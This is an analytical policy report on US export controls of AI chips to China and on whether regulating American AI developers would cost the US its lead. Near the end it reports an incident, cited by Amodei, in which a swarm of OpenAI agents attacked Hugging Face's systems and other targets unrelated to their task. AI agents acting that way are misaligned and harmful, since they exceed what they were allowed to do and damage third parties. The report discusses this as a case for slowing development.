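The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of the market in 2025, and predicted 8 per cent for Nvidia and 50 per cent for Huawei in 2026. The Nvidia forecast is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures. By IDC's count, Nvidia would have 17 per cent of 2026 units even if it shipped nothing in the second half of the year and the market stayed the same size. Bernstein may be measuring revenue rather than units, or its forecast may be too low.

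### What happened to the H200

Sales of the H200 are the best available test of who is keeping Nvidia out of China, because for most of 2026 Washington allowed them and Beijing restricted them.

According to McGuire, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy before. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that President Trump's decision in December 2025 to allow its sale followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. The 25 per cent payment to the government was a tariff, because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports but not on imports. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, therefore had to enter the United States before going on to China.

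The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies sought to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

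In July the number of licensed buyers was growing, but deliveries were still negligible, the trade newspaper Digitimes reported (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing was holding up the deliveries. That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips first for inference.

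The first deliveries came in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of each company's American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips by 25 October. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips.

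| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| American companies asked to sell | 3.4 million |
| BIS approved | More than 879,000 |
| Beijing was reportedly willing to admit | Fewer than 200,000 |
| Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October | About 80,000–96,000 |

Another 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission, according to two anonymous sources in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. That many chips would cost $15 to $18 billion, several times what Nvidia says it sold to China that quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or they had come through other sellers, or the sources were wrong.

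On 17 November Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason, but Beijing's limits, the Megaspeed investigation and the new American rule on overseas data centres could each have contributed. Nvidia's forecast, which runs to the end of January 2027, includes no such sales.

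Beijing caused most of Nvidia's lost H200 sales in 2026. Its limit on imports was lower than the number of chips BIS had approved, so Nvidia would probably have sold no more even if BIS had approved all 3.4 million. If Beijing had admitted every chip BIS approved, sales could have reached $22 to $26 billion.

Washington bears more of the responsibility for lost sales of newer chips and for sales lost in earlier years. BIS doesn't allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so nobody knows how many Beijing would let in. Beijing began restricting H20 imports only in July 2025, after most of the fall in Nvidia's market share in China from Huang's figure of 95 per cent to Bernstein's 40 per cent. The controls also gave Chinese officials good reason to distrust American suppliers, although Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry.

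China refused Nvidia's H20, and when Washington later offered a much better chip, Beijing turned most of those away too. Before that offer, in December 2025, McGuire thought the H20 refusal was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Beijing might still be holding out for Blackwell, but a simpler explanation is that it wants enough Nvidia chips to train its best models and is reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. If so, Washington can't restore Nvidia's old share by lifting its controls.

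### Does Huawei have chips to spare?

Defenders of the controls reply that foreign rivals can take over customers only if they have chips to sell them. City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2025 that Huawei could not meet demand in China any time soon, much less compete abroad.

Rising prices suggest that good substitutes are still scarce. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Rui Ma, the founder of Tech Buzz China, said in June that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply.

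Forecasts that Huawei would soon make chips in very large numbers have been wrong so far. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy*, whose author runs an AI data-centre management company, predicted in 2025 that Huawei would be making 5 million chips a year by 2026. IDC's count for the first half implies about 1.1 million a year in China, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million.

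In the short run, Huawei's output depends on how much memory and how many working dies its suppliers can make, and extra customers don't change that. If Huawei sells every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market, keeping Nvidia out doesn't increase the number it sells this year. But it lets Huawei charge more and forces some customers to put up with Huawei's software. The market-share argument therefore depends on what Huawei does with the profits and experience over the next several years.

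Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a large protected market, which subsidies alone could not provide. He cites a scenario in which they ship 9 to 10 million AI chips a year by 2030. If those chips were as fast as Huawei's average chip today, their total computing power would be about a quarter of that of Nvidia's 2026 output. Castellano acknowledges that manufacturing limits could hinder this growth. A protected market helps Chinese chipmakers only if their main shortage is money, and for now they are shorter of memory and advanced chipmaking machines.

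The $70 billion in his title is the list price of more than six million Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese customers were interested in buying, according to Reuters. It doesn't measure business that Huawei has won. A month earlier, Reuters had reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker card that complies with the export rules, for over $35 billion. Both figures imply about $11,700 a card, so they probably describe the same product. Chinese companies evidently want millions of Nvidia's cards, even the weaker ones. Domestic chipmakers would get this business only if the American or Chinese government blocked the sales, and only as fast as they could make the chips.

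Other suppliers have gone further in replacing American sales of chipmaking machines, where they do have capacity. Chinese toolmakers had less than 15 per cent of their home market before the American controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025, according to CSIS figures cited by the Internet Governance Project. Their share is about 40 per cent for etching and thin-film deposition tools. But Beijing has created some of this demand by requiring Chinese factories that seek approval for new capacity to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, a rule in force since December 2025.

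### Leaving Nvidia's software

Nvidia's customers depend on its software as well as its chips. Most AI developers write their programs in a general framework such as PyTorch, which passes the heavy arithmetic to lower-level routines. Nvidia and others have spent many years tuning these routines for Nvidia chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. To move to a Huawei chip, a developer needs a replacement for each routine that runs about as fast as the original and gives the same results. One slow routine can slow down a whole training run. CUDA also has more users, which makes it better for each of them because someone else has usually met the same problem and fixed it.

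Export controls can make a developer switch to Chinese chips when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose moving to Ascend chips would cost a company $50 million in engineering time and save it $5,000 a chip. Switching would save money only if the company bought more than 10,000 chips. If it can't get Nvidia chips at all, it has to pay the $50 million however few chips it needs. If the controls were later lifted, its software would already run on Ascend, so it could choose between the two each time it bought chips. This lasting effect is why the software step is the strongest part of Huang's argument.

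Chinese developers appear to be partly following this path. Inference is easier to move because engineers can tune the software for one finished model and then run it millions of times. Training is moving more slowly. Except for Meituan, the leading examples, DeepSeek and Moonshot, still seem to rely on Nvidia for their most important runs.

Rented and smuggled Nvidia chips have kept many Chinese developers on CUDA. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres could therefore speed up the move to Huawei's software while reducing the compute available to Chinese labs. Castellano expects the rule to push Chinese companies to invest more in computing capacity at home.

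CUDA's hold is also weakening for reasons unrelated to China. Google and Amazon already use chips they designed themselves. AI models are getting better at rewriting programs in another language, which would help both Chinese and American developers leave CUDA. Nvidia could lose much of its software advantage even if it could sell in China without restrictions.

### Huawei's sales outside China

There is little sign so far that Huawei sells AI chips abroad in large numbers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that a national project would use 3,000 Ascend chips. Her office withdrew the statement within a day or so, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascends in Malaysia. That summer Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older chips to potential buyers in the Gulf and Thailand, but no sale had been confirmed. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a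 Chinese-owned data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips of any make.

Production figures give a rough limit on Huawei's chip exports in 2026. If Huawei made half of its expected 1.5 million chips in the first six months, that was 750,000, and IDC counted 572,000 shipped in China. The other 178,000 would equal about 107,000 H100s, not much more than the 88,000 or so in the single allocation that Washington approved for the Emirati company G42. Many of them were probably still in Huawei's warehouses or its own data centres, and output may be higher in the second half. Beijing could still send some chips abroad for political reasons while Chinese companies don't have enough. But Huawei could hardly supply another country with a very large data centre at present.

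McGuire argues that selling more chips to China could protect Nvidia's market share at the expense of other American companies. American cloud companies are spending about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese rivals, partly because the Chinese companies can't get enough chips. If China could buy millions of H200s, Alibaba and others could build data centres abroad and compete with Amazon and Microsoft. Beijing's requirement that most H200s stay outside the mainland might have encouraged them to build abroad if sales had continued.

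### The satellite controls of 1999

People who expect export controls to damage American industry often point to satellites. Congress moved commercial communications satellites to the State Department's munitions list in March 1999, after investigations into whether the American manufacturers Loral and Hughes had helped Chinese engineers learn from failed rocket launches. From then on, even sales to friendly countries generally needed an arms-export licence, and getting one could be slow and unpredictable.

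An often-quoted industry figure puts the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 per cent before the change and about 50 per cent in the years after it. European companies gained the most. Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites that it said contained no parts covered by the American arms rules, and China launched several of them. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force, American space companies blamed the rules for more than $2 billion in lost foreign sales over four years. Congress authorised a reversal in its defence act for 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in late 2014.

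There is disagreement about how much of the decline the rules caused. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after 1999, so manufacturers were competing for fewer orders. Customers buy only a couple of dozen large communications satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts can move market share by many percentage points. European manufacturers were already improving, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper until about 2002. But a product line designed to avoid American parts is direct evidence that the rules drove some customers away. The surveyed companies had a reason to exaggerate their losses, but they were also the ones who knew which buyers had left.

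The satellite case is only partly comparable to AI chips. European manufacturers could offer a comparable satellite straight away, whereas Huawei can't match Nvidia's newest systems. The satellite rules also burdened sales to almost every country, while the chip controls have mostly targeted China. The two cases become more alike when Washington extends licensing to buyers elsewhere, as it did in November 2026 for chips going to Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries. Data-centre companies there may start to value suppliers that need no American licence, even if their chips are slower, though for now the shortage of such suppliers protects Nvidia.

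### What other American exporters lost

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Crosignani, Han and other economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere, measured the cost of export controls across many industries. It compared American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under controls with similar companies that were not affected. The affected suppliers cut ties with Chinese customers, including some the controls didn't cover, and the study found no evidence that they replaced those customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

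The Internet Governance Project cites Federal Reserve estimates that affected American companies lost an average of about $1 billion each in market value, or $158 billion in total. Revenue fell by 8.9 per cent and employment by 7.3 per cent. These substantial losses contradict the idea that exporters can usually sell elsewhere what they can't sell to China.

The Internet Governance Project also argues that controls hurt American companies more than Chinese ones, because the Chinese targets lost only $18 billion in market value. That comparison is weak, partly because Huawei, the most important target, has no publicly traded shares, so its losses can't appear in a stock-market total. A company can also lose technology it badly needs without a large fall in its share price, if investors expect the government to support it.

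Averages also don't show that some companies gain from controls. Micron, the largest American memory maker, has been a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking technology, according to a Reuters report that the Internet Governance Project cites. Tighter controls would hold back Chinese memory makers such as CXMT, which compete with Micron.

Nvidia is very different from the average exporter in these studies. Its revenue doubled in a year in which it sold almost nothing directly to China, because other customers wanted every chip it could supply. American makers of chipmaking tools are more exposed to foreign competition, since Chinese factories can already buy many similar machines from Japanese, Dutch or Chinese suppliers.

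## Whether regulating AI developers at home gives the lead to other countries

Jensen Huang warned about rules on selling chips, and many politicians and executives make a similar prediction about rules on building AI models. They say American developers would lose time obeying rules that foreign developers wouldn't face, so customers, researchers and influence would move abroad.

Even rules that aren't very burdensome can have this effect, because customers can switch models in an afternoon, with nothing to ship. Their payments then help fund a foreign lab's next model, researchers go where the most advanced work is, and the country with the most widely used models gets more say over technical standards. If AI also speeds up AI research, the loss could be permanent. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who said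 that if your country falls behind, it could be "impossible for you to ever catch up".

The argument has had powerful supporters in government. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against it. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, supports both light regulation at home and strict export controls, and sees no contradiction between them.

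Industry used to be more united on this. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for protection from burdensome state laws, arguing in part that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with them. By the end of November 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on how capable AI may become.

### Four kinds of rule and their status

The argument that regulating AI developers at home gives the lead to other countries applies to some rules much more than others. It is stronger against a limit on the pace of research, which is meant to slow the lab down, than against a requirement to publish a safety plan, which takes up some of its lawyers' time.

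| What the rule does | Main American examples | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requires disclosure | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| | Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Proposed in Congress |
| Requires approval before release | MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Proposed in Congress |
| Limits data-centre building | One-year ban in New York | Under debate in July 2026 |
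| Limits growth in capability | SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft |
| | Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Introduced in December 2026 |
| | OpenAI's capability limits | Company proposal, no legal force |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups a new Illinois law with these two, although the Illinois law will also require annual independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws stops a developer from training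 or selling a model.

Disclosure could still hurt if it gave away useful methods, but SB 53 lets companies black out trade secrets. The law may also cover fewer models than intended. It defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer.

Companies have a better complaint about the number of such laws, since every state could demand something different. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another House draft, which its sponsors haven't formally introduced, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The three main federal proposals of late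 2026 all leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

All three bills would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it remains closest to a disclosure law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. If they are right, the administration already accepts some delay to releases, despite its objections to regulation.

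A lab that needs approval before releasing a model loses sales while it waits, but its research doesn't necessarily slow, because it can use the finished model to help build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would limit this by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release.

Limits on building data centres restrict compute, the largest American advantage. By July 2026 a one-year ban on AI construction in New York, linked to Governor Kathy Hochul, had become part of a wider argument among Democrats, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) briefly mentions. Amodei considers opposition to data centres "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

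A ban on new data centers in one state would mostly send builders to another, and the three largest American sites are already spread across Tennessee, Texas and Indiana. A national freeze would be more serious. Suppose American labs start with ten times as much compute as Chinese labs and add none for a year, while Chinese compute grows 2.5-fold. The American advantage would fall to fourfold. If methods also improve sixfold a year, the time Chinese labs need to reach the American level would fall from about ten months to six. This estimate assumes a high growth rate for China, which is short of chips, and leaves out American companies' option of building abroad. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) instead calls for faster permits and grid connections, because China can add power much more quickly.

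Limits on capability growth are the newest kind of rule, and the argument that regulation gives the lead to other countries fits them best. They mainly target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. In California, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom called in November for the state to have the power to cap self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on the report's recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A bill from state senator Josh Becker would limit the computing resources available to frontier developers, according to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*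 (White).

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. They also acknowledge that countries have a growing interest in having the most capable systems.

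Federal limits are unlikely to take effect soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with 56 Senate seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president can veto them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. If it passed, most of its measures would start 18 months later, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately.

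### How fast a delay uses up the lead

A single two-month delay to all American labs takes two months off the American lead and does no further damage. If the labs run permanently slower and Chinese labs keep their pace, the lead shrinks every month:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (1 − American speed)

Speed here is a fraction of the normal pace. At 80 per cent, American labs make 0.8 months of normal progress each month while Chinese labs make one, so the gap closes by 0.2 months each month. An eight-month lead therefore lasts 40 months (8 ÷ 0.2). The table also gives results for a three-month lead, because measured leads range from about two months on popular tests to eight on unfamiliar ones.

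| American speed | Three-month lead lasts | Eight-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 months | 80 months |
| 80% | 15 months | 40 months |
| 67% | 9 months | 24 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 16 months |
| 0% (a halt) | 3 months | 8 months |

A country loses its lead once its total delay equals that lead, whether the delay comes all at once or gradually. After 40 months at 80 per cent speed, American labs would have made 32 months of progress, eight fewer than at full speed, and their eight-month lead would be gone.

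A delay to every model can either set a lab back by a fixed amount or keep slowing it down. If regulators take two months to approve each model while the lab works on the next, every release is two months late, but the delays don't add up. If the lab has to wait for approval before it can continue, each model adds another two months. A lab that normally needs four months per model would then need six, so it would work at two-thirds of its old speed.

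Anthropic now imposes a wait of this second kind on itself, leaving 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. For a lab that takes 120 days per model, a 14-day wait could cut its speed to 90 per cent, a 60-day wait to 67 per cent and a 90-day wait to 57 per cent. A 90-day wait could use up an eight-month lead in about 19 months. These figures are upper limits on the slowdown, because engineers can do other useful work during the wait, including safety tests they would have to do anyway.

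Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead or about a sixth of an eight-month one. But the national lead depends on the best American model. If OpenAI and Google carry on as before, Anthropic's delay may lose it customers while barely reducing the national lead. A law that imposed the same delay on all three companies would protect Anthropic from losing business to the other two, but it would shorten the national lead by the length of the delay.

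### Why a follower may slow down too

The table assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace whatever American labs did. Part of their progress comes from American methods and models, however. If a share *c* of the follower's progress depends on the leader's, a slower leader also slows the follower:

months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ ((1 − American speed) × (1 − c))

If half of Chinese progress depended on American progress, an American slowdown to 80 per cent of the original pace would slow China to 90 per cent, and an eight-month lead would last 80 months instead of 40. If China could only copy American work, it would never catch up.

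Nobody has measured *c*. The accusations of distillation imply that it is substantial, but Chinese labs have also made real advances themselves. The share would fall as the gap closed, because a lab that is nearly level has less to copy. The formula therefore overestimates how long it would take to close the last part of the gap. A rule that delays a model's release also delays distillation from it, so the rule slows American companies' imitators somewhat too.

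### China regulates its developers too

Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that the United States would not lose its lead by regulating AI. They thought Chinese language models were years behind, depended heavily on American research and faced strict rules of their own.

China's rules for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has to register it and pass a security assessment if the chatbot could influence public opinion, and the chatbot's answers must reflect "core socialist values". Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after the government approved it. Baidu may have needed some of those five months for its own reasons. Approvals later became routine, and the internet regulator had registered 302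 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Later evidence supports only part of the 2023 argument. China's lag has fallen from years to months, so the United States has much less room for delay than Toner and her colleagues thought. But Chinese labs made those gains while their government required registration and testing before release. Such rules evidently don't prevent fast progress, which weakens the case against similar American requirements.

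The Chinese example is less useful for judging limits on the pace of AI development. China's rules mainly concern the content that public services may produce, and they exempt research and products that companies don't offer to the Chinese public. A Chinese lab can train the largest model it has chips for, use it internally and sell it abroad without passing the domestic test. If the United States limited how fast AI capabilities grow, China would have no equivalent rule to slow its own labs.

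Beijing's industrial policy probably holds Chinese developers back more than its content rules do. Beijing turned away many H200 chips in 2026, which a government that put winning a race to the most capable model above everything else would probably not have done. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services than about reaching human-level AI, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about that goal.

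### Have rules driven firms or users away?

An American lab would find it difficult to move abroad to escape regulation. About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the lab would need new data centres or have to keep using American ones. Nearly all the chips it could buy would be American designs, and the US government could attach conditions to their export. The lab would still have to obey the rules of any country where it sold its products. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Researchers can leave more easily than companies, and a new company can start abroad, but it would still need a great deal of compute to compete at the frontier.

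There is very little evidence on how frontier AI rules affect developers' location, releases or investment. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and no published study appears to have isolated its effects. Anthropic and OpenAI are still based in San Francisco. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of seven countries and the EU, but it scores only the policies as written, not their effects.

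Research on older digital rules shows that regulation can do harm. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that the law drove out about a third of the apps, and that the number of new apps fell by half. But most app makers are small, and a compliance cost that closes a two-person business may be trivial for OpenAI. For this reason, the American laws exempt small developers from their main requirements.

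A more direct test came in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data regulator. In their first analysis, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools that get round blocks. In a later version with more data, they found that less experienced programmers did more and better work during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. Because the findings changed between versions and cover only a few weeks, they are weak evidence about a country's long-term position.

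Companies have also withheld products from strictly regulated markets. Google launched its Bard chatbot in 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator raised concerns. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models excluded developers based in the EU. Neither decision reduced the American lead, because both companies are American. Companies would find it much harder to withhold products from California or the whole United States.

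Europe's weak position in AI, which some people cite as proof that regulation drives the industry away, has several possible causes. The AI Act is an unlikely one, because its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, when American companies were already far ahead. The GDPR may have contributed, but Europe also has less investment capital and fewer large technology companies, and nobody has convincingly separated the effects of these factors.

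Investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay is some of the little evidence from 2026. Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay and the 14-day wait. One morning's trading proves little, because the shares had been volatile since they were first sold less than two weeks earlier, but the rise does count against the idea that investors always punish a company for slowing down.

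Customers can move to foreign models even if every American company stays where it is. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, reports that within a year of their launch, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, according to Chan. These customers moved mostly to save money, at a time when American rules on developers were light or absent. Regulation didn't start this trend, but it could add to it if it kept American models off the market for long.

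Open-weight models also limit what a domestic rule can achieve. If Washington holds back a model that is good at hacking, a Chinese open-weight model may reach the same level six or seven months later, and anyone will be able to download it. The rule can't stop the ability from spreading, but it gives defenders those months to repair their software, which could be very valuable.

### Can the lead pay for caution?

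In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. He fears that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thinks that an additional year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown need not end the American lead.

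Even an eight-month lead is too short to cover a delay of a year or two. To gain more time without falling behind, the United States would have to slow China as well, through tighter chip controls, less copying or an agreement. Anthropic itself wants to preserve the democracies' advantage in compute. The controls would have to be severe, since even cutting off all new chips to China would add only about six months to its lag each year. American labs could then run at roughly half speed without losing ground, but actual controls have fallen far short of a complete cutoff.

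In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks Amodei still asks for too little. Lifland is part of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to become extremely capable soon. He believes reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require a deal with China. He recommends an immediate pause while the two governments negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. By the arithmetic above, the United States would already have lost its lead if the pause had lasted more than three to eight months, unless China had slowed too.

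*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the lasting American advantage is about nine times as much compute, which a slower pace would leave intact, and that the lead in months is the wrong measure of how much the US can slow down. As AI takes over more research, compute can substitute for researchers, so a country with more of it could speed up again later and regain its position. Brose and Parrack both expect AI to accelerate AI research, but they disagree about what decides the race. A country that loses its lead may never recover it if having the better model matters most, but the country with more chips should recover if the number of copies it can run matters most.

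Parrack also considers the serious objection that China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't. At the end of 2025, all the AI chips in China had the arithmetic speed of about 1.8 million H100s, roughly the same as OpenAI's 1.7 million. A single Chinese national project could therefore in theory have matched a leading American lab, even though China had far less compute than the United States overall. In practice, China would have had to shut down most of its AI services, and many of its chips are slow or scattered. American labs have also grown a great deal since. But antitrust law may prevent them from combining their efforts, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination among them would need the government's help.

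Slowing down would put much less of the American lead at risk if China agreed to slow down too. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) supports a slower pace only if Washington seriously tries to secure matching restraint from China. Each side would have to check that the other was complying, which Amodei acknowledges would be difficult. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects Beijing to reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to be ready to slow China's progress if it refuses a deal. The United States might therefore have to give up part of its lead to get an agreement, as well as threaten to use its control of chips.

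Unreleased models make it hard to know how long the United States could delay without losing its lead. If American labs are further ahead internally than their products suggest, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview, they have more time for safety work than the published lags imply. But Chinese labs also hold models back, and nobody outside those labs knows how good the models are. Evaluators working inside American companies could tell the US government how capable those companies' unreleased models are, but it would still have to guess at the capabilities of the Chinese ones.
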